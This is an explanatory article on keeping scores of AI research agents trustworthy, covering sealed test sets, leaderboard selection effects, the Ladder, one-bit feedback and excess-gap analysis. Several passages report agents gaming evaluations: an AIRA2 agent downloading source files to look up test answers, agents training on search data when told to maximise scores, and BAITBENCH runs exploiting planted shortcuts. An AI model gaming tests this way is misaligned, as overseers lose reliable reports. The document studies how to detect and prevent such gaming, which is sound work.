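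Repeated scoring also made the private set a less reliable test. Cioppa and colleagues note that by 2024 the organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 puzzles, and that the organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting. For the following year's contest, ARC Prize (2025) moved the live leaderboard to the semi-private set and reported scores on the private set only once, after entries closed.

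*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that scores are 10–20% lower on private puzzles than on public ones. Only 13 of its 66 papers give both figures, so it is hard to know how the other 53 would have done. Some of the drop may also come from the private puzzles being harder.

A custodian checking a research agent can often avoid ARC Prize's dilemma. The leaf agent may run on a commercial language model, but it hands over a small image classifier that the custodian can run on a computer in a locked room, so the agent's provider never receives the sealed photographs. If the finished method itself sends each photograph to a commercial model, the custodian faces the dilemma again and has to rely on a contract. By Sculley and colleagues' strict rule, the set has then leaked on its first use.

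Kaggle divides its test data into two parts. Participants see their scores on one part while the contest runs, and learn their scores on the other, private part only at the end. Sculley and colleagues consider platforms like this trustworthy keepers of hidden data, though as current or former Kaggle employees they have an interest in saying so. Google, which owns Kaggle, also builds models that others might want Kaggle to test. They also describe errors made by the keepers of the data. In the contest to find alien signals, the organisers processed the recordings in order of their labels and forgot to reset the files' timestamps, so competitors could work out the answers from them. In other contests, an old copy of the private data was still public.

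Thousands of competitors hunt for such slips on Kaggle and usually find them fast. A custodian with one leaf dataset and one agent doesn't have that many people checking, so it's worth asking a colleague to spend an afternoon trying to predict the labels from file names, dates, sizes and order before the agent's model is given the photographs.

The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), a US collection of medical images, opens most of its images to researchers and withholds a smaller part for testing their algorithms. This suits a team that wants to develop on the open images and be scored independently. But both parts come from the same collection, so, as with any random split, the withheld images aren't independent of the open ones, even though the team doesn't hold them.

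### Custodians who also sell training data

Scale AI runs the SEAL leaderboards, which rank language models on private questions, partly by the judgement of its own expert annotators. It also sells training data to model developers. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) reproduces a page on which Scale lists OpenAI and Cohere as customers, and Scale ranks both companies' models. Scale therefore has a financial reason to please developers it ranks. Bansal and Maini focus more on what could go wrong even if everyone acts in good faith. The training questions a curator sells may resemble its test questions, and annotators may prefer answers written in the style they taught the models.

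The researchers simulated the annotators' part of this with two language models of about equal standing, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as two rival companies. Each model answered the same 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's, gave both copies 805 new requests, and asked GPT-4o and Claude to pick the better response to each.

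GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred that copy only 39.1% of the time. Neither figure alone would reveal bias, because one copy may really be better, but the gap of nearly 12 percentage points must come from the judges. Under a rating system like those leaderboards use, GPT-4o's choices put that copy 7 points ahead of the other, while Claude's put it 81 points behind.

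The judges were language models, and human annotators might favor their own style less. Bansal and Maini also say they did not see the effect in SEAL's rankings at the time. The experiment matters most for tests in which someone judges the quality of work such as a research agent's write-up of its findings. A classifier's score on leaf photographs depends less on taste, though the labels still depend on whoever decided which leaves were diseased.

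The proposed remedies come from finance, where rules require firms to put barriers between departments with conflicting interests. An evaluator would publish its financial ties to the developers it ranks, and different organisations would handle training data and testing. Disclosure is easy and would have spared Epoch much of its trouble. But it doesn't correct a biased score, and a reader who learns of a conflict still has to guess its effect.

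### Private tests, public winners

Even an independent custodian can produce misleading results if developers choose which scores to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found this problem on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors ask a question, compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories.

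A company can raise its published score through chance alone by entering several copies of a model and publishing the highest result. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were around 20 points, so the difference is not surprising. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The researchers' simulation of entering more versions is less useful, because the paper gives the gain as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

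In the leaf example, suppose a developer sends a custodian 27 classifiers, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and the custodian scores each on 1,000 sealed photographs. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 27 scores would on average be about two standard errors too high, at roughly 82.5%. If the classifiers tended to miss the same photographs, their scores would differ less and the best one would be less inflated. But the developer could publish the 82.5% as a score on sealed data and truthfully say that the custodian was independent.

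The Arena also gave companies test material, because a company that serves its own model receives every question visitors ask it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the site's data. To measure the effect of such data, they trained models with different shares of it. Raising the share from nothing to 70% lifted the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, but had limited benefit on other tasks. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena and began the study after suspecting that the site was showing its models too rarely. They disclose this, and the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on their motives.

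Two of their recommendations carry over directly to sealed tests of research agents. The custodian should publish every score, with no option to withdraw it, and should limit how many versions a developer may test privately (they suggest three at a time). Only the custodian can enforce these rules. For a single agent, the equivalent is a public log with the date, frozen version and score of every sealed test.

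### Results that nobody can reproduce

Keeping a test secret also makes the custodian's mistakes harder to find. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. Outsiders could have helped find them sooner if they could have read more than a handful of the questions. Wrong answers in a test can also change its conclusions. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites a corrected version of GSM8K on which Llama 405B made eight times as many errors as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the two had made equally many on the original. That correction was possible because GSM8K was public.

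Sculley and colleagues argue that no published, fixed test can stay free of leakage, and that researchers who must choose should prefer a trustworthy score to a reproducible one. Others can still repeat the procedure with new data, even if they can't repeat the test. ARC Prize preserves some reproducibility by requiring teams to publish their code before they receive an official private score, so outsiders can at least rerun the method on their own puzzles.

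Cruz and Aji think that a test can be secret and reproducible at different times. They propose an exam modelled on the school Olympiads, which would run as follows:

1. The organisers publish the rules, including the format of the answers, the limits on time and tools, and the method of scoring.
2. People submit problems in confidence, and a small committee selects and checks them. Anyone who contributes a problem may not enter a model.
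3. The committee seals the problems, the scoring code and the answers in an encrypted file and publishes its hash, a short code that would change if anybody altered the file.
4. Participants freeze their systems without knowing the problems, or even what kinds of problem to expect.
5. The organisers run every system once under the same conditions. If they find a fault in the scoring, they disclose it, fix it and rerun everyone.
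6. After the scores come out, the organisers release the problems, the answers and the code.

Requiring each developer to freeze a single entry before anyone sees a problem limits how much they gain from private trials, though they can still use other tests to pick that entry from many versions. The hash stops the organisers from secretly replacing questions that a favoured entrant did badly on. Releasing the test lets outsiders find wrong answers and unfair questions.

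Cruz and Aji do not report testing the idea, and they list its weaknesses. A short exam may favour whichever abilities its committee happened to include. Problems that look new may closely resemble problems already on the web. Models that run on their owners' servers could be changed during the exam without the organisers knowing, so they would be ranked separately from models the organisers run, with a warning that the evidence is weaker. The exam also needs people to write hard problems, keep them secret and give up their chance to compete.

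After release, nobody can rely on the exam to test later models, as with GSM1k. Cioppa and colleagues consider this acceptable for science, where others need to check and reuse the data. When a government agency is choosing a supplier, they would keep the data secret permanently, because a trustworthy decision matters more there than a reproducible one. They suggest that organisers can run both kinds of test side by side. They consider it most dangerous for a buyer to rely on public benchmarks or vendors' own scores. Anyone who accepts an agent's own account of its results is in the same position.

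A leaf project can run a small version of the exam without a committee. The custodian publishes a hash of the labelled photographs before the agent starts, scores the frozen model once, and then releases the labelled photographs so that a plant pathologist elsewhere can dispute the labels. The custodian keeps the second set of 3,000 sealed for the next model.

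## Limiting what scores reveal while the agent works

A sealed set protects the final score, but the agent still needs scores on the search data while it works, and those can mislead even if nobody cheats. Suppose the leaf agent trains 150 classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and scores them on 200 search photographs. Each score has a standard error of 2.8 points. The highest of 150 independent scores is on average about 2.65 standard errors above the true accuracy, so an agent that picks the top scorer would report roughly 87.5% for a classifier that gets 80% of new leaves right.

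The inflation grows slowly with the number of classifiers, reaching about 9.5 points with 1,500 of them. Adding photographs reduces it much faster, and with 5,000 photographs the inflation from 150 classifiers would fall to about 1.5 points.

The real inflation is smaller than this because the scores aren't independent. All the classifiers see the same 200 photographs, so if those happen to be easy, every score rises. Picking the highest score adds inflation only when scores differ, and similar classifiers disagree on few photographs. If the right and wrong answers of any two classifiers have a correlation of 0.5, the inflation falls to about 5.3 points, and at a correlation of 0.9 it falls to about 2.4. For an agent that keeps making small changes to one script, the correlation is probably closer to 0.9.

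### When each attempt builds on the last

The calculation above assumes that the agent trained all 150 classifiers without seeing any scores. Adaptive reuse can do much more damage, because each score reveals a little about the hidden labels and the agent can combine what it learns. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs neither skill at recognising leaves nor any photographs.

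The attacker submits sheets that randomly label each photograph "healthy" or "diseased" and notes each sheet's score. It keeps the sheets that got at least half the labels right and takes their majority vote on every photograph. By luck, these sheets are right slightly more than half the time on average, and the vote combines their small advantages. With 150 sheets and 200 photographs, the best single sheet would score about 59% and the vote about 69%. With 1,500 sheets, the figures are about 62% and 94%. On any other photographs, the vote would still be right only about half the time.

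With k submissions scored on n examples, the error from picking the best of k fixed models grows like √(log k / n), while the attack's error grows like √(k / n). Rounding the scores doesn't help much. Blum and Hardt's result covers any rounding finer than 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for the 4,000 labels in their simulation, so a server that rounded to the nearest whole percentage point would still be open to the attack.

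An honest agent that keeps every change that raises its score and drops every change that lowers it also gains from luck, though less efficiently than one submitting random sheets, because some of the changes it keeps will have helped only on those photographs. ARC Prize's 10,000 scores on the same 100 puzzles raised the same concern.

### Counting what the agent could have ended up with

It is possible to put a limit on this damage without knowing anything about how the agent thinks. For one model fixed before anyone scores it, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of its score on n examples missing its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n). If the agent could have ended up with any of M models, the chance that at least one of them misses by that much is at most M times larger. Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for ε gives

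ε = √( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) )

Here M is the number of models the agent could have reached, which may be far more than it trained. With the agent's training data and random choices held fixed, its final model depends only on the feedback it gets, so M can't exceed the number of possible feedback histories. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, call this a description-length bound. If a short message is enough to pick out the final model, that model belongs to a small set, and its score can't be far from its true performance.

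With 5,000 search photographs and a 5% chance of failure, ε is 1.9 points for a single model fixed in advance. If a score server returns 50 exact scores, each could take any of 5,001 values, and ε rises to about 21 points. If it returns 50 yes-or-no answers instead, there are 2^50 possible histories and ε is 6.2 points. These worst-case limits hold whatever the agent does with the feedback, including the voting attack, though the actual error will usually be far smaller.

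### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is a server that releases a new score only when a submission beats the best score released so far by more than a step the custodian chooses, say 2 points. The server rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of the step. If a submission falls short of that threshold, the server repeats the old score. For example, if the best released score is 80%, the server reports 80% for a classifier that scores 81.3% and 82% for one that scores 82.7%.

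This works because the released score can't rise very often. With steps of 2 points, it can rise only about 50 times between 0 and 100%. A list of the submissions at which the score rose, with the new scores, describes the whole feedback history, because every other submission returned a number the agent already had. The number of possible histories therefore grows slowly with the number of submissions. A smaller step gives more precise scores but allows more rises. With the best step size, the error shrinks in proportion to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than √(log k / n), even if all the models are fixed in advance.

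The Ladder's guarantee is weak at the scale of a leaf project. With 5,000 photographs and 50 submissions, even the best step size gives a bound of about 18.5 points. A custodian using the Ladder would therefore have to rely more on its performance in experiments, which was good.

For those experiments, Blum and Hardt replaced the fixed step with a statistical test, because it is hard to choose a step that suits a whole contest. The server compares the new submission with the best one example by example and releases the new score only if the gain is more than one standard error of the difference. Suppose two leaf classifiers disagree on 40 of 500 photographs. If the new one is right on 25 of those and the old one on 15, the gain is 2 percentage points against a standard error of about 1.3, and the server releases the score. If the new one is right on 22 and the old one on 18, the gain is only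 0.8 points, and the server withholds the score. The test is loose, roughly equivalent to a 15% significance level, and Blum and Hardt call it heuristic because the agent's choices violate its assumptions.

They then ran the voting attack on 4,000 random labels. The ordinary leaderboard's scores moved further from the true scores with every batch of submissions. The Ladder's error stayed at about the level expected from choosing the best of that many random submissions, even after the attacker adapted its method to the Ladder. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. The rankings barely changed, and the only differences in the top ten were among places 5 to 8. That contest had shown little overfitting in the first place, so the replay is evidence that using the Ladder does little harm, but it doesn't show that the contest needed it.

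Both experiments had one leaderboard per participant, but a research project may run many agents at once. *The Ladder* reports a separate running best score for each team, which works only if no team opens a second account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test examples needed to keep the error within a given limit grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Eight agents that read each other's notes are in effect one participant with eight accounts, so a custodian who gives each agent its own Ladder leaderboard would need roughly eight times as many test examples.

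### One bit per submission

Bertran and colleagues simplify the Ladder further by not releasing any scores at all during the run. The server answers each submission with one bit of information, "improved" or "not improved". The procedure is:

1. Before the run, the custodian fixes the largest number of submissions (50 in their experiments) and the largest number of improvements (7).
2. The agent trains a model on the training data and submits it.
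3. The server scores the model on the search data and compares it with the best so far. The first submission always counts as an improvement.
4. If the new model is better, the server stores it as the new best and returns "improved". Otherwise it returns "not improved".
5. The run ends when the agent reaches either limit, and the server hands over the last model it stored.

The error bound comes from counting histories again. The first answer is always "improved", so everything the agent has learned by its seventh improvement comes down to which six of the other 49 submissions were also improvements. There are 13,983,816 ways to choose six things from 49. Bertran and colleagues split the 5% chance of failure equally between the seven possible improvements, and for the j-th one the formula becomes

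ε_j = √( ln(2N_j/δ_j) / (2n) )

where N_j is the number of ways to choose j − 1 submissions from 49, and δ_j is 0.05/7. With 5,000 search examples this gives:

| Improvement | Possible histories | Largest error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 |
| 3rd | 1,176 | 3.6 |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 |
| 5th | 211,876 | 4.2 |
| 6th | 1,906,884 | 4.5 |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

All seven limits hold at once with 95% confidence, so the custodian can also use them to check whether the agent really improved. If the first leaf classifier scored 80% and the seventh 88%, the first has a true accuracy of at most 82.4% and the seventh of at least 83.3%, so the agent did improve. The limits are tighter for very accurate classifiers, because their scores vary less by chance. For a model that scored 94% on 5,000 images, a sharper version of the formula gives a range from 2.5 points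 below the score to 2.0 points above it.

The custodian has to fix both budgets before the run. If someone picks the budgets after seeing the run, to make the bound look best, the guarantee no longer holds. The bound also gets looser with fewer examples. With 200 search photographs, the limit at the seventh improvement would be 23.5 points, and no rule about feedback can make up for a set that small.

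When several agents work together, it seems sensible for them to share one running best score. Giving eight agents 50 submissions each and a joint limit of seven improvements would raise the last figure in the table from 4.7 to only 5.9 points, much less than if each agent had its own server.

### Does the agent need the numbers?

One would expect an agent to do worse if it can't see its scores. Bertran and colleagues tested this with agents built on Claude Opus, on eight tasks:

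- predicting income from census records
- classifying synthetic gene-expression data
- judging whether a sentence is positive or negative
- classifying the images in CIFAR-10
- classifying ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories
- training an image generator
- training a model to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer
- training a small language model

The agents could not open the search data, which ranged from 5,000 to 50,000 examples on the classification tasks. A separate sealed set of the same size measured how well the models did on new data.

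On all eight tasks, agents that saw only "improved" or "not improved" matched or slightly beat the sealed-set scores of agents that saw full scores, with three runs of each. On the five classification tasks, where the bound applies, the bound on the gap between search and sealed scores ranged from 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the actual gap ranged from 0.0 to 1.9.

Bertran and colleagues think the agents were choosing between quite different strategies, with effects large enough to detect from a simple yes or no. That may depend on how much room there was to improve. They limited each training run on a graphics processor to 5 or 10 minutes, and the final ImageNet model reached only 66%. An agent trying to gain the last half-point from a mature method might need numerical scores more.

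Their other experiment limited what came out of the agent, rather than what went in. An agent with ordinary scores worked for up to several hundred rounds. Each time it reached a new best score, another copy of the model read its records and summarized the winning strategy in at most 64 or 32 tokens (chunks of text, often a short word or part of one). A fresh agent then had to build the model using only the summary and the training data, without the search data, the original code or the records. For the task of judging sentences, the summary contained only the name of a public language model to start from and a handful of training settings.

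There were 41 new bests across the eight tasks. With either length of summary, the fresh agents came within 5% of the original search score, or beat it, in 38 cases. Two of the failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. For the language model, even shorter summaries worked down to 16 tokens, but performance collapsed at 8, when the summary lost details such as the batch size. Fresh agents with a blank summary did only about as well as the original agent's first attempt, so the summaries contained useful information.

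If a 32-token summary is enough to rebuild a model without the search data, the model can't depend much on quirks of individual search examples, because the summary is too short to describe them. I would put less weight on the formal guarantee. Assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound for a 32-token summary and 5,000 examples is almost 20 points, because it covers every possible string of tokens, including nonsense. It also applies only to the fresh agent's model, not the original. The 5% tolerance is generous, since for a classifier that scores 94%, it allows a copy that scores 4.7 points lower, a bigger difference than many of the gains that research agents report.

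### Runs pushed to overfit

To check that their test could catch bad runs, Bertran and colleagues also tried to produce some. They told the agents that their only goal was to maximise the search score and let them read the search examples and labels directly. On some tasks the researchers also shrank the search set, to 200 images for CIFAR-10, or added wrong labels that reward memorising. The agents exploited the search set on every task, for instance by training on it or mixing it into the training set.

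Of 102 new bests in these runs, 38 had a search score more than 10% better than the sealed score. Bertran and colleagues gave fresh agents a summary of each strategy, this time up to 128 tokens long, and flagged any case where the fresh agent's score was more than 5% worse than the original search score.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Overfit (38) | 38 | 0 |
| Not overfit (64) | 6 | 58 |

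The check caught every overfit model (100% sensitivity) and cleared 91% of the others (91% specificity).

The figures are impressive, but the cheating was crude. The agents had trained on the search data, which locking the files would have prevented, and the check only had to find gaps above 10%. These results are little evidence that it would catch the subtler case, in which an agent without access to the data gains two points through hundreds of rounds of feedback. False alarms would also matter more in practice, where overfitting is rarer than in runs designed to produce it. If 5 models in 100 were overfit, then at the same rates the check would flag all 5 along with about 9 sound ones, so most of the flags would be wrong. A flag is a reason to look more closely, and the check is useful when no sealed data exist, since it needs none.

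Neither the one-bit server nor the short summary would help if the language model had memorised the search data during its own training. Bertran and colleagues doubt that this happened, because the agents improved gradually instead of starting with their best model. They concede that data newer than the language model would be a better test.

### Why reuse has done less harm than theory allows

When researchers went back and checked, they found nothing nearly as bad as the worst cases above. The main evidence comes from two 2019 studies, both of human researchers.

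In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Researchers had been tuning models on the old test sets for almost a decade. Accuracy on the new sets was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet, which is consistent with overfitting to the old sets.

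But if the field had been fitting its models to the old test images, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because they came after the most tuning. They lost the least. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The ranking of the models hardly changed on either dataset, and each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they recovered almost exactly the original ImageNet scores by keeping only the easiest images they had collected. But they couldn't separate the effects of tuning and harder images for any single model.

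Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided this problem by using 120 Kaggle contests. Kaggle usually splits the test examples at random, using some for the running scores and keeping the rest private until the end, so a systematic difference between a submission's two scores mostly reflects adaptive reuse. The scores agreed closely apart from a few outliers, although some contests had more than 20,000 submissions. Even among the top submissions, overfitting typically inflated accuracy by less than one point.

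Most of the outliers had an obvious fault. In a contest on decoding brain recordings, the organisers had split the data by person instead of at random. Other contests had tiny test sets, one with 209 examples in each part. Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting the reuse of test data makes machine learning any more reliable, and suggest that differences between datasets are the more pressing problem.

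One explanation for the mildness is that the models are similar, which also shrank the best-of-150 inflation. Bertran and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Mania and colleagues that proves tighter bounds when models mostly agree. Another explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that an analyst who uses the test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best is unknowingly running the Ladder. Bertran and colleagues' own explanation is that successful strategies are short lists of familiar choices.

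I don't think the 2019 results settle whether reuse is harmless for research agents, because Kaggle limited how often participants could submit and human researchers can't run hundreds of experiments overnight. Bertran and colleagues provide better evidence. Their agents saw full scores for up to several hundred rounds and still didn't overfit, though they had at least 5,000 search examples. A 2025 reanalysis by Schneider and colleagues found that automatic tuning of settings often overfits, usually mildly but sometimes badly enough to pick settings that did worse than the defaults.

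### A fixed hidden score against the agent's own

An agent may do badly because its search score is a poor measure, long before it has reused a good one too often. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) studied this with a research agent from Meta. The agent keeps a pool of candidate solutions, and eight workers, each with its own graphics processor, change or combine the best ones. The researchers ran the agent on 30 of the Kaggle contests in MLE-bench for up to 72 hours, three times each.

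In the full system, Hambardzumyan and colleagues divided the labelled data once, before the search began. The agent trained on 80%. Another 10% was the search data, which had hidden labels and was scored in a separate container, so the workers saw only the score. The last 10% was for choosing the final submission and gave no feedback. In the comparison condition, the agents made their own splits, wrote their own scoring code and reported their own scores, as most research agents do. The measure is percentile rank, roughly the share of entries on the human leaderboard that the agent beat.

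| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, hidden score | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents' own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The agents that relied on their own scores gained nothing from the last two days of the 72-hour run. The paper's text gives the benefit of the hidden score as 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72, but its results table implies 15.0 and 19.7. The standard errors are around 4 points, so the advantage is clear with either set of figures.

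Earlier researchers had blamed this kind of stagnation on overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested that explanation by choosing the final submission with the search data instead of the untouched 10%. If the agent had overfit the search data, the results should have been noticeably worse, but they changed only marginally. The team concludes that noise caused the stagnation. When each candidate is scored on a different split, a mediocre one with a lucky split beats a good one with an unlucky split, and the next round builds on the mediocre one.

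Bugs can inflate scores even more. In a contest on predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, one agent stored the labels as text, while its scoring code expected numbers. The scoring function raised no error and returned a perfect score for any predictions. A search that relied on self-reported scores would have kept this solution as its best for the rest of the run.

The comparison changed several things at once (who split the data, who wrote the scoring code, whether the agent could see the labels), so we can't tell which mattered most. All of them take little extra work for a custodian who already runs a score server. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also don't rule out real overfitting when agents get more computing power.

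Limiting what search scores reveal doesn't stop an agent from finding the answers elsewhere. On a second benchmark, of 20 research tasks, the same system beat the best published result on 11. Hambardzumyan and colleagues read all the code and found that only six of the 11 results were clean. On a set of financial questions, the agent got a perfect score by downloading the original public files and looking up the test answers.

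### What submission caps cost

The usual way to limit feedback is to cap the number of scores, which is simple to explain and enforce. But with 5,000 search photographs, the counting bound gives a worst-case error of about 4.6 points for two exact scores, nearly the same as for 50 one-bit answers that include at most seven improvements. An agent limited to two submissions would have to do almost all its work without feedback.

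In practice, an agent that couldn't see outside scores would set aside part of its training data and score itself on that, as the agents in the *AIRA2* comparison did. Those scores would include any noise and bugs from its own scoring code. A strict cap can therefore make the agent rely on the kind of scores that worked badly in that comparison. A daily cap also wastes an agent's main advantage, its speed, because an agent that finishes an experiment in ten minutes has to wait until the next day to find out whether the idea worked. Anthropic faced these trade-offs when it gave a group of automated researchers a score server.

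One-bit feedback has drawbacks. The agent gets the same "not improved" for a slightly worse idea and for a broken script, so it has to catch its own bugs on the training data. It can also reach the limit of seven improvements early if it makes a series of half-point gains in the first hour. Allowing 400 submissions and 20 improvements would avoid that, but with 5,000 examples the worst-case error at the twentieth improvement would be 9.0 points, and bringing it back to 4.7 would take about 18,000 examples. A fix that needs less data is to borrow the Ladder's step and count a submission as an improvement only if it beats the best by, say, a full point.

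How strict to be depends on how much search data there is and whether a sealed test will follow. If the custodian has 5,000 search photographs and 3,000 sealed ones, full scores from a fixed, hidden search set are probably good enough, since the sealed test will reveal any serious inflation. If there are too few photographs to seal any, the one-bit server is worth the inconvenience, because its bound is then the only guarantee available. With a few hundred photographs in total, neither approach can support a claim of a small improvement, and the money is better spent on photographing more leaves.

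## Scoring the finished work and reading the gap

When the leaf agent's time runs out, it hands over a classifier and a claim, for example that the classifier gets 80% of the search photographs right while a standard method gets 70%. The custodian scores the classifier on the sealed photographs and it gets 72%. The 8-point drop may come from overfitting, but the sealed photographs may also be blurrier or show the disease at an earlier stage, which would lower the score of even a classifier that hadn't overfit. To tell these explanations apart, the custodian has to score another method on both sets of photographs.

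### The sealed test, step by step

1. Before the agent starts, the custodian writes down the claim to test, the measure, the reference method, the number of repeats, and how to count a run that crashes.
2. When the run ends, the agent names one version as its final work. If it names none, the custodian takes the version with the best search score.
3. The custodian freezes that version by copying its code, settings and trained model to a place the agent can't reach, and records a hash of the files. The custodian does the same for the reference method.
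4. One scoring program scores both methods on the search data and the sealed data, in a single batch.
5. The custodian retrains both methods from several random starting points (seeds), chosen in advance, and scores each result the same way.
6. The custodian publishes every run, including crashes and any run left out, with the reason.

In step 2, scoring all the agent's versions on the sealed data and reporting the best would bring back the best-of-many inflation that the sealed set was meant to avoid. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, which gives agents 24 hours on each of 29 machine-learning tasks, avoids this by picking the version before scoring it on sealed tests. The agent can submit as often as it likes but sees only validation scores. Whenever a submission sets a new validation record, a separate program scores it on the sealed tests.

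Freezing has to cover everything the agent could still change. In the chess task of *OWE-Bench*, an agent trains a language model on chess puzzles through an outside service and never holds the model itself. The service stores the chosen version with hashes tied to that attempt. After the agent's environment shuts down, a separate program checks the hashes and tests the model on 1,000 private puzzles with two random seeds, without running any of the agent's code.

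Scoring both methods in one batch removes other explanations for a difference between them. If the custodian scored the reference method in March and the agent's method in June, someone might have corrected labels or updated a software library in between. A single batch also prevents anyone from using the first result to decide whether to score the second method. Because both methods are scored on the same photographs, the custodian can compare them photograph by photograph and needs fewer examples to detect a difference.

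Before the custodian looks at any sealed scores, the repeats in step 5 show how much of the claim came from a lucky run. Retraining is the right test for a claim about a method. If a farmer will use one particular trained classifier, the custodian should also score that classifier, since a retrained copy could be better or worse.

### From a raw gap to an excess gap

Suppose the averages over all the repeats come out like this:

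| | Search photographs | Sealed photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference method | 70% | 67% | 3 points |
| Agent's method | 80% | 72% | 8 points |
| Agent's lead | 10 points | 5 points | 5 points |

The reference method lost 3 points, so harder photographs can explain about 3 of the 8 points that the agent's method lost. The remaining 5 points are the excess gap. The agent's lead shrank by the same amount, because subtracting along the rows or down the columns gives the same number. The custodian should report a gain of 5 points, which is half of what the agent claimed but may still be worth having.

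The excess gap combines four scores, so it is less certain than any one of them. With 5,000 search photographs, 3,000 sealed ones and a correlation of 0.5 between the two methods' right and wrong answers, the excess gap has a standard error of about 1 point and a 95% interval from about 3 to 7 points. With 200 photographs in each set, the interval would run from about -4 to 14 points, so the custodian couldn't tell whether the lead had shrunk. Variation between training runs widens both intervals.

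Subtracting points also assumes that harder photographs lower every method's score by the same number of points, which is often false. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test, the best model lost 2.9 points and a much older one lost 12.5. With the best model as the reference, the older one would seem to have an excess gap of 9.6 points, although it predated most of the tuning on the old test.

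The custodian can instead compare how much the errors multiplied. In the leaf example, the reference method's errors rose by a tenth, from 30% to 33%. The same proportional rise would take the agent's errors from 20% to 22%, but they reached 28%, so the excess is 6 points by this method. The two calculations roughly agree here, but they disagree in the CIFAR-10 case, where the best model looks worse by this method because its errors grew by a factor of 2.8 and the older model's by only 1.9. If the two calculations disagree about which method did worse, the difference between the methods' gaps isn't evidence of overfitting in either method.

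The best protection is a reference method that scores close to the agent's, or several references of different strengths. If people have been tuning a published method on the search photographs for years, its own gap includes some overfitting, and subtracting that gap makes the agent look better than it should. A plain method with default settings is less prone to this but usually scores lower, so including one of each helps.

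An excess gap shows that part of the lead didn't carry over, but it doesn't identify the cause. The agent may have fitted the search photographs over hundreds of rounds, trained on some of them, or found a method that works well only in good light. A zero excess gap doesn't rule out a fault that both methods and both sets share, such as the white bench behind the diseased leaves.

### What a planted shortcut does to the gap

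*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tests whether gaps expose faults by planting faults in datasets. It uses three kinds of dataset, each containing a shortcut that raises the score on a public test set but is useless on held-out data the agent never sees. In the first, several rows come from the same source, like several photographs of one plant, so an agent can look up the source's answer in the training data. In the second, each public test row has near-copies in the training data with the same answer. In the third, the answers are coin flips, so any score above 50% comes from luck or from fitting the public answers.

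In the first kind, about 40% of the variation in the answers comes from a pattern that an honest method can learn, 40% from an offset specific to each source, and 20% from noise. An honest method that has learned the pattern has a typical error of about 0.77 standard deviations on both the public set and new sources, so it shows no gap. A method that averages the source's four training answers has an error of about 0.5 on the public set. New sources have no training answers to average, so its error there is at least 0.77. The leak therefore produces a gap of at least 0.27 standard deviations, which comparison with an honest reference would reveal.

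Seven agents each did 180 runs, at three dataset sizes. Two language models then judged whether each finished solution had exploited the public test, and on average they said that 57.1% had. The median gaps of the two groups were far apart. (The judges' verdicts are counted separately, so a run can appear twice.)

| Task and measure | Verdict | Number of verdicts | Median gap | Share worse on held-out data |
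|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip task, accuracy | Exploited the test | 135 | 25 points | 96.3% |
| Coin-flip task, accuracy | Did not | 689 | 0.5 points | 69.4% |
| Other two tasks, size of error | Exploited the test | 1,076 | 1.005 | 100% |
| Other two tasks, size of error | Did not | 340 | 0.012 | 72.4% |

Most of the clean runs also did slightly worse on the held-out data, so the size of the gap matters. A custodian who treated any drop as a sign of cheating would raise many false alarms. On the coin-flip task, that rule would flag about 608 verdicts, and only about 130 of them (21%) would be for runs that the judges thought had exploited the test.

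The table makes the separation look cleaner than it would be in practice. The judges saw the held-out scores and were instructed to flag any solution that showed the task's expected gap, so Prasad and colleagues describe the comparison as a check that the labels make sense, not as independent validation. The planted shortcuts were also large. In a real project, a two-point gain from the test set might be hard to distinguish from a two-point difference in difficulty between the test and held-out data.

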